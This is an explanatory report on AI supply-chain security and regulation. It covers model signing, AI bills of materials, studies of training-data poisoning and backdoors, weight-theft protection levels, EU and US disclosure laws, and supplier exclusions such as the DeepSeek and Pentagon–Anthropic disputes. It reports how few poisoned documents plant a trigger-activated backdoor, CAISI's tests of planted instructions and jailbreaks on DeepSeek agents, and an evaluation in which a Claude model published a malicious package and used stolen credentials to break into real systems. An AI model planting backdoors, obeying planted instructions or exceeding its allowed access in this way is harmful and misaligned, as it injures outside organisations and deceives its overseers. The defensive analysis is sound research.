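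Step 5 is easy to do badly because anyone can tamper with a model and sign the altered copy from their own account, and that signature will be valid. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, users therefore enter the signer identity they expect when they verify a model. Developers can also use ordinary key pairs or certificates they issue themselves, according to OpenSSF, but then users need a trustworthy way to get the right public key.

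It isn't clear how many developers sign their models. HiddenLayer, which sells model security products, reports that Nvidia's model catalog and Google's Kaggle are adopting the specification. Sigstore still labeled the signing software "alpha", meaning an early version, in its October release, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025).

As with chip firmware, a valid signature proves where a model came from, but not that it is safe. The signature will still be valid if the developer unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, or if an employee planted a hidden behavior before the company signed it.

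Signatures also don't help customers who use a model through an API, because these customers never receive the files. Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that no production system signs a model's individual answers in a way that ties them to a particular version. A government tester who evaluates a model through an API therefore has to take the developer's word that customers will get the same version. Chip attestation could help if the signed report included a hash of the weights.

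### Listing the ingredients

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of the components in a piece of software. The AI version adds models and datasets. Here is a shortened entry for an invented customer-service model, in a format called CycloneDX:

```
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "publisher": "Example Labs",
  "name": "support-chat",
  "version": "2.1",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c41..." }],
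  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{ "type": "machine-learning-model",
                    "name": "open-base-8b", "version": "1.0" }]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "datasets": [{ "type": "dataset",
                     "name": "support-tickets-2026" }]
    }
  }
}
```

The entry shows that Example Labs built its model from one called open-base-8b and trained it on support tickets. If researchers discover next year that open-base-8b has a hidden backdoor, a bank that keeps such entries can search them to find every affected product. Without the entries, the bank would have to write to each supplier and wait for replies.

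The entry would not have warned the bank, because it names the dataset but doesn't describe the individual documents in it. Example Labs could also have left something out. Sharif notes that the two main formats record a model's lineage without cryptographic proof. A company can sign its bill of materials, but the signature only shows who made the claims.

The two formats are CycloneDX, whose maintainer, the security foundation OWASP, added machine-learning entries in June 2023, and SPDX 3.0, which has separate profiles for AI and datasets. Garberding (2026) compares them in a July presentation. Governments have since described what a list should contain:

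- On May 12, 2026, the G7 (2026) countries' cybersecurity agencies issued minimum elements for an AI SBOM, after work led by Italy and Germany. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French agency, expects the list to change as AI develops.
- On July 29, a larger group of agencies published CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which covers software in general. It replaces US guidance from 2021, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*.

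The G7 guidance is voluntary, but the law firm Morgan Lewis thinks it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU AI Act (*US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026). The drafters call an AI SBOM by itself "not sufficient" and want companies to connect it to tools that look for known vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*.

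### How much poisoned data it takes

Poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor, because the testers don't know the trigger and the model behaves normally without it.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. That would have made large models harder to poison, since they train on more text. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in the largest experiment of its kind up to then (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with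 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens.

The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of data, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total. They measured success by how much the perplexity of a model's text, meaning its unpredictability, rose after the trigger. A rise of more than 50 means the text is visibly degraded.

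The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, and perplexity rose by more than 200. It worked even on the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of that model's training data. If the attack had required 0.1% of the data, it would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

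The result held in two other settings. The researchers resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

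It's unclear how far this applies to frontier models. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier compute example is 15 times as large as the biggest one in the study and trains on 77 times as much text. If 250 documents were still enough, they would be about 0.000002% of its data, but the study included no model near that size. The behaviors it tested, gibberish and a change of language, are also simple. A backdoor that makes a coding assistant insert a security hole under particular conditions might need far more examples.

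The study also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the post-training that developers do before release. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which gibberish backdoors survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They also cite work in which backdoors persisted better in larger models, but the researchers had planted those backdoors after pre-training. So there is good evidence that an attacker needs few documents to plant a simple backdoor in a mid-sized model, but much weaker evidence that it would still work in a finished product.

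Developers can filter training data to prevent backdoors, but filters can miss some attacks. Souly and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment in which a model learned to give a specific response to a prompt, though neither appeared in its training data, so a filter that searched for them would find nothing. Developers can also search the finished model. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that looks for hidden triggers in open-weight models. It needs the weights, so outsiders can't run it on a model sold only through an API, and it works best on backdoors that always produce the same output.

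### Malicious packages and models

Attacks through software packages happen regularly, while the poisoning of training data has so far been shown mostly in the laboratory. In September 2025, a self-spreading worm called Shai-Hulud compromised more than 500 packages in npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The worm stole passwords and access keys from developers who installed the packages. AI companies download code from the same kinds of registries.

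In 2026 an AI model carried out such an attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on July 30 that Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, during a test of its hacking skills. The test environment was online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran it, although the instructions described it as a simulation without internet access.

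The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's defenses removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its infrastructure.

Anthropic discovered this only in late July. It reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a large repository of open models. The review found two more incidents in which Claude models had accessed real organizations' systems, the earliest in April. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by the time it published hadn't noticed anything.

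A signature would have correctly identified the account that uploaded the package, but the 15 systems could still have run it. A bill of materials wouldn't have prevented the damage either. After PyPI flagged the package, though, companies with an up-to-date bill of materials could have quickly checked whether they had installed it.

Model files can also contain malware. Some older formats can store code alongside the weights, and that code runs as soon as someone loads the model. Newer formats that hold only numbers avoid this. *AI in every product*, by the law firm CMS, reports that security researchers found about 100 models on a large public repository that ran malicious code when loaded. The repository's scanning partner reported around 350,000 unsafe or suspicious findings. That figure counts warnings, and one model can trigger many. Researchers have also demonstrated a way to get a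 malicious model past the repository's checks.

### Protecting weights against theft

A thief who copies a frontier model's weights gets the result of a training run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The thief can also remove the safeguards, and the developer has no more control over the stolen copy than over published weights.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard scale for protection, with five security levels defined by the strongest attacker each should withstand. A summary of the same title by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways attackers could get at the weights. The budgets below are RAND's upper limits for a single operation. The measures are typical examples, and each level builds on the measures of the one before.

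| Level | Attacker it should stop | Budget | Examples of measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Software updates, two-step login |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | $10,000 | Weights kept on company servers, central monitoring |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and malicious insiders | $1 million | Few copies, few people with access, a program to detect insiders |
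| SL4 | Routine operations by states with strong hacking agencies | $10 million | Weights encrypted even during use, tight limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion | Isolated networks, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware |

Limits on outgoing data are useful because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. Over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection, a thief could copy the 400-gigabyte model above in about five minutes. If outgoing data were limited to 100 kilobytes per second, the copy would take 46 days, but the connection could still carry roughly 25,000 tokens of answers per second. A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need about 12 days, so the developer also needs someone to watch for unusual traffic.

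Little is publicly known about which level developers have reached in 2026, and the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, can offer only a personal estimate. Anthropic said in May 2025 that the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 targeted criminals and other non-state attackers, and not sophisticated state operations. That would put the protections around SL2 or SL3 on RAND's scale, but Anthropic did not use that scale, and the description is the company's own.

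No one appears to have achieved SL5 yet. RAND judged in 2024 that it was not yet feasible and would probably need help from national security agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo later proposed a national program to reach it, and the first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* followed in 2026. Nevo also warns that AI models will increasingly help less well-funded attackers. A gang with a $1 million budget may soon be able to do what used to take a state agency, so a developer that doesn't improve its security could become more vulnerable.

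Even perfect security for the weights would not protect the know-how for building the next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to this knowledge and lists 44 ways of stealing it. Its theft is harder to prevent than theft of the weights, since an employee can pass on an important training method in a short conversation.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they secure unreleased weights, but it doesn't set a minimum level of security. The EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, and the EU Code of Practice gives the details. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), has the most specific reporting rules for software security. It covers software and hardware products that connect to a device or network.

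Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any vulnerability in their product that somebody is actively exploiting. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) defines a severe incident as one that harms the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or that leads to malicious code being introduced or run. Manufacturers submit the reports through a single online platform to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

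| Deadline | What the manufacturer sends |
| --- | --- |
| 24 hours after becoming aware | An early warning, mainly naming the product and the type of event |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | The general nature of the problem and the measures taken |
| 14 days after a fix is available (vulnerabilities) | A full description, including severity and impact |
| One month after the 72-hour report (severe incidents) | A full description, including the likely cause |

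"Becoming aware" means having a reasonable degree of certainty after a first assessment, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the reporting duty also covers old products, even after the manufacturer stops supporting them. Most other duties start on December 11, 2027, including risk assessments, security updates and an SBOM. The law requires the SBOM to cover only top-level components, so it may omit the packages nested inside them, where problems often occur.

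The CRA's reach over AI models depends on how a model gets to its users. Garberding's presentation treats AI systems as products under the act, so that it applies alongside the AI Act. This is too broad. Under the Commission's final guidance of July 2026, the law covers software that users receive and run on their side, while software that runs remotely usually falls outside it, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). There is an exception for remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and that its product needs in order to work. Applied to AI, these rules seem to lead to the following results:

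| How people get the model | Does the CRA apply? |
| --- | --- |
| Through a website or API only | Mostly not |
| Through the developer's own downloaded app | To the app, yes. Probably also to the model behind it, because the app can't answer without it |
| Inside another company's product | To the product, yes, and that company is responsible for it |
| As weights for sale | To any code that comes with them, yes. For the weights alone it is arguable |
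| As free weights | Mostly not, unless the developer uses them to make money in other ways. Companies may have lighter duties as "stewards" of open-source software |

The weights are a hard case under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) because the act defines software as "computer code". The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) explains this term as instructions in machine code or a programming language. A file of weights contains numbers that software uses, so a developer could argue that it isn't code. The Commission may issue separate guidance on how the CRA and the AI Act fit together.

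A company that substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer under the CRA, and CMS considers fine-tuning a strong sign of substantial modification. Orrick's account of the guidance on software updates suggests a narrower test, based on whether the change affects the product's purpose, security risks or compliance. Under that test, retraining a chatbot to sound friendlier would probably create no new duties. The test does not consider the amount of compute used, which is the deciding factor under the AI Act.

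A developer would probably not have to report the theft of weights from its research cluster under the CRA. The reporting duty concerns the security of products, and the guidance excludes the manufacturer's internal systems, such as those for building software. A company that ran the malicious PyPI package on its own servers would probably not have to report it either, unless the intrusion also compromised a product it sells.

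National market surveillance authorities enforce the CRA, with support from the Commission and ENISA, so the AI Office isn't in charge even when the product is a chatbot. As of July 27, 2026, the EU had not formally listed any technical standard that manufacturers could follow to be presumed compliant, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). According to the same guide, when the reporting platform opened in September, its form for exploited vulnerabilities had no field for when the manufacturer became aware of the problem, which is when the 24-hour reporting period begins. An authority that suspects a late report has to ask for the company's own records.

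## Excluding suppliers judged untrustworthy

Some doubts about a supplier remain even after its signatures are verified and it passes inspection. A government can then exclude the supplier. An authority names a company, product or country and bars it from government, from critical sectors such as energy and telecoms, or altogether. Because the authority doesn't have to wait for a breach, it can guard against hidden weaknesses, but it can also ban a company on thin evidence.

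### From suspicion to ban

Exclusion laws differ in detail, but most involve similar steps:

1. Trigger: a breach, an intelligence report or a failed negotiation draws officials' attention to a supplier.
2. Evidence: officials write a risk assessment, which may be partly classified.
3. Notice: the authority tells the supplier its reasons and gives it time to answer. Many laws let the authority postpone this step in an emergency.
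4. Decision: a senior official makes a written finding, often including that no milder measure would work.
5. Scope: the order lists the products and systems it covers, and sets a deadline for removing them.
6. Appeal: the supplier asks the authority to reconsider or goes to court.

The United States has several such laws. Two of the routes below come from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

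| Route | Who decides | What the official must find | What a ban can cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FASCSA exclusion orders | Homeland Security, Defense or the Director of National Intelligence, on the advice of an interagency council | A supply-chain risk from "any person" | Agencies under that official, and their contractors' work for them |
| FASCSA section 4713 | The head of one agency | The same | That agency's purchases of covered technology |
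| Section 3252 of the defense code | The Secretary of Defense | A risk of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | National security systems |
| Commerce rules on information technology | The Secretary of Commerce | An unacceptable risk from technology linked to a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia | Private sales anywhere in the country |

The Commerce rules have the widest reach. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used them to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software to anyone in the United States. The first public FASCSA exclusion order, issued in September 2025, was much narrower. It kept the Swiss software company Acronis out of certain intelligence systems.

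The European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act in January 2026. At present, member states mostly decide for themselves which suppliers to exclude, under voluntary guidance for 5G networks. The proposal would let the Commission designate countries that pose cybersecurity concerns, list high-risk suppliers controlled by those countries, and bar those suppliers from key parts of critical infrastructure. Mobile operators would have 36 months to remove equipment from listed suppliers. The proposal cannot take effect until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

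### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, became widely known in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone can download. Within weeks, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and Australia, Taiwan and several US states banned DeepSeek from government devices. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February and allowed them again in April. Congress later banned DeepSeek at the Pentagon through the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, so no official had to make a finding about the company.

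Most of these governments worried about foreign legal control. Under its privacy policy, DeepSeek stored user data in China, where a 2017 law obliges organizations to support state intelligence work. There was also some technical evidence, as the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database containing chat histories open to the internet. The exposure looked like carelessness, and DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it.

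The data argument applies to DeepSeek's app and API. A company that runs the downloaded weights on its own isolated servers sends no data to China, but the weights could still contain a backdoor.

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and GPT-5-mini matched DeepSeek's general performance at 35% lower cost.

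The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to process, and agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on the American frontier models. R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests to get around safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

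Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, called the report political and correctly pointed out that CAISI had found no backdoor, spyware or data theft. A model that follows planted instructions is a poor choice for an agent that reads a ministry's email, but the same would be true of a badly trained American model. Comparing the models is also difficult because developers can put extra filters around hosted models, while downloaded weights come without them, though the comparison group did include one open-weight American model, gpt-oss.

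The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, added to suspicions by the way it presented the results. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, used them to argue that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". OpenAI, whose models were in the comparison, had urged the government that March to consider restricting Chinese models. None of this makes the measurements wrong, but DeepSeek has since replaced the models tested.

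### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had trusted Anthropic for years before excluding it. It granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), whose account of the dispute is based on documents and sworn statements.

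In fall 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow its model Claude to be used "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are in tension, because the designation implies that Claude is a danger, while invoking the Act implies that it is essential.

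| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| February 27 | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announces the designation and forbids military contractors any commercial activity with the company |
| March 3 | Hegseth signs formal determinations under section 3252 and FASCSA |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
| March 26 | The California court suspends the section 3252 designation |
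| April 8 | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the FASCSA designation |
| August 27 | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| September 25 | The appeals court upholds the FASCSA designation, 2–1 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The government stated its grounds in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited the company's contract terms, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and a question an Anthropic executive had asked about Claude's use in an operation.

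The government's technical case against Anthropic narrowed in court. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, or see what users type. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Cloud providers and the department test each new model before use, though the backdoor experiments suggest that such tests could miss a hidden trigger. However, every developer's models carry that risk, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

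### Why the two courts disagreed

Judge Rita Lin in California found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in section 3252. The law covers an adversary who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system, and she read this as aimed at covert acts, which don't include openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the department had skipped required steps. It never explained to Congress which milder measures it had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael's office, although the department's rules assign it to the Under Secretary for Intelligence.

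Lin concluded that the designation was a pretext and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. The evidence included an email Michael sent the company on March 4, the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. Her ruling leaves the department free to stop buying from Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity between contractors and Anthropic, which would have covered work unrelated to the military.

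In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reviewed the separate FASCSA designation. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic may have "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant under this law.

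The disagreement therefore comes partly from the wording of the two statutes, but the courts also emphasized different facts. Lin treated the two restrictions as purely contractual because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. The appeals court looked at the restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court also cited tasks that Claude had refused, even though Anthropic later resolved the problems. The refusals that the government raised repeatedly in California occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security work.

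The statutes don't explain why the two courts differed on free speech. Lin found retaliation, while the appeals court found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute rather than Anthropic's public advocacy. It noted that the department had kept doing business with the company through years of that advocacy.

The courts also disagreed on notice. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation, because nothing in the record showed an emergency. Hegseth had declared an urgent national security interest under FASCSA, and the appeals court accepted a hearing after the designation. Anthropic (2026) told that court that it did not receive one determination, dated March 3, until March 19. The company had received the department's decision on reconsideration by June 4, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic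 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears in a list with sabotage and malicious acts and should therefore mean something similarly hostile or deceptive. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) likewise criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

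The FASCSA designation remains in force. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed a rehearing on November 18. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive, which is a small sample. The California injunction against the section 3252 designation also remains in force.

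The surviving ban covers the Defense Department's systems and contractors' work for it, not the whole federal government. Its limits are unclear. One example, from National Law Review, is whether a contractor may keep using an accounting tool that runs on Claude if the tool indirectly supports a defense contract. Some contractors may drop Anthropic entirely to be safe, so the ban could affect more work than it legally covers.

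### Three different grounds

Technical evidence of compromise is the easiest ground for exclusion to test, because another laboratory can examine a malicious update or an exposed database. The supplier can also fix the fault and ask the authority to lift the ban, so the authority should name the fault and what would count as repairing it. CAISI's findings on DeepSeek are technical evidence of weak safeguards, not of compromise, though they could justify keeping those models out of some tasks.

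A supplier can be excluded on the ground of foreign legal control, which means what a government could order it to do. The supplier may have done nothing wrong, and no software patch removes the risk. Officials can assess the risk from ownership records, data locations and the country's laws. The same reasoning applies to every company in that position, so officials have less room to single out an unpopular one, but honest companies are penalized too. This ground supports a ban on DeepSeek's app well, but a ban on running its weights offline needs a further argument about what might be hidden in them.

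A disagreement over terms of use involves nothing hidden, since the buyer can read the contract. It can still cause operational problems, because a model that refuses a task during a military operation creates difficulty for the commander whether the cause is a hacker or the company's principles. But the buyer can usually solve this by choosing another supplier. In the February meeting, Hegseth said the department had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

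The government answered that ordinary procurement rules might leave Claude in the supply chain through subcontractors. This is the best argument for using an exclusion law in such a dispute, but Michael's memo didn't include it, and Lin pointed to existing rules that restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred.

### How much discretion

One argument for broad discretion is that officials may have to act on intelligence they can't publish, and waiting for proof of sabotage may mean waiting until a system fails. Another is that judges have little basis for second-guessing military needs. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during an active conflict. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First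 Policy Institute adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even without bad intent, and that accountable officials should make decisions about war.

The same breadth makes the power useful for punishment. National Law Review warns that under the majority's reading, the government could designate a software company merely because it can cut off non-paying customers or send out updates. Nearly every modern supplier can do both, so officials could choose almost any target. The prospect of designation alone may make a company reluctant to refuse a government request or criticize policy. Anthropic estimated that the original measures, if reinstated, would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The appeals court was skeptical of the reputational harm, noting reports that the company's valuation had passed $900 billion.

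Excluding a supplier can also help its competitors, whatever the purpose of the exclusion. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after it said it would cut ties with Anthropic. Neither court found that the government acted to help OpenAI. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

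## Disclosure, incident reporting and enforcement powers

An exclusion order tells a government nothing about the developers whose models it goes on using. Legislatures have turned to disclosure for that, and most of the laws they have enacted on frontier models work in much the same way:

1. The developer writes a safety framework, publishes it and follows it.
2. With each new model, it publishes a report on the model's abilities, limits and risk assessments.
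3. If something goes seriously wrong, it tells an authority by a fixed deadline.
4. If it fails to do any of this, the state can seek a penalty.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above a stated level until the developer has added filters. It then gives the test result in its release report. If the developer skipped the test, California's Attorney General can sue it for breaking its framework.

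| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Over 10^26 operations in training | Over 10^26 operations in training |
| Heavier duties for | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main duties | Framework, release reports, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Framework, release reports, incident reports, registration with the state |
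| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

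Illinois SB 315, which the state approved in 2026, has the same core. According to CSIS, it also protects whistleblowers, which RAISE does not.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the state's penalty at up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Publicity and the risk of a lawsuit probably matter more to such a company than the fine.

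The definition of an incident limits the law further. Under SB 53, unauthorized access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The other two kinds of incident are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If someone stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would therefore have no incident to report to the state.

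### Enforcement in the EU

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models form a sequence, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, traces through the AI Act:

1. **Information request.** The Office demands technical documents, summaries of training data or test results.
2. **Model evaluation.** If the documents aren't enough, or the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the Office can test the model or appoint experts to do it. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including to source code.
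3. **Corrective measures.** If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, the Office can tell the developer to comply or to reduce the risk.
4. **Market restriction.** In the worst cases it can restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.
5. **Fine.** The Commission can impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

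The 3% figure is the higher of the two for any company with more than €500 million in turnover. For Alphabet, Google's parent, it would exceed €9 billion. A developer can also be fined for withholding information or refusing access for an evaluation, even if it hasn't released a dangerous model.

Before evaluating a model or ordering measures, the Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. EU competition law has a similar procedure. Accepting commitments is quicker than litigation, but the Commission gains little if they are vague.

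The Office took the first of these steps with its information requests of August 29. Christoph cites the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, as a precedent for what may follow. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that Act's duties taking effect, but issued no fines in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case. A developer that breaks the AI Act this winter could release several more models before a two-year case ended.

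### The Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents. It leaves the details to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as it does for cybersecurity. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while non-signatories have the same legal duties and must show compliance another way.

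The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign. Christoph notes that the Commission promises signatories more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. This incentive to sign only works if the Office treats the two groups differently in practice.

The Code's safety chapter also sets deadlines for a first incident report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

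| What happened | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The chapter covers stolen weights whether or not anyone is injured, so on this point it is much stricter than California's law.

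### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has passed nothing comparable. The leading proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. It sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the one below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added |
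| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new or substantially changed model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published framework; yearly registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use; a yearly outside audit |
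| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed verification organization |

The amounts cover the previous 36 months and include the developer's corporate group. A June draft set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), so the July bill covers companies with far lower sales. But a developer must meet both tests, so a rich laboratory with nothing yet on sale would still not need a framework, as in California.

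A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the rules and receive the reports. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Commerce could not bring a smaller model under the act if it turned out to be dangerous. The AI Office, by contrast, can designate such a model.

A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The bill's definition of an incident resembles California's but does not require that anyone be hurt, so any theft of weights or loss of control would count.

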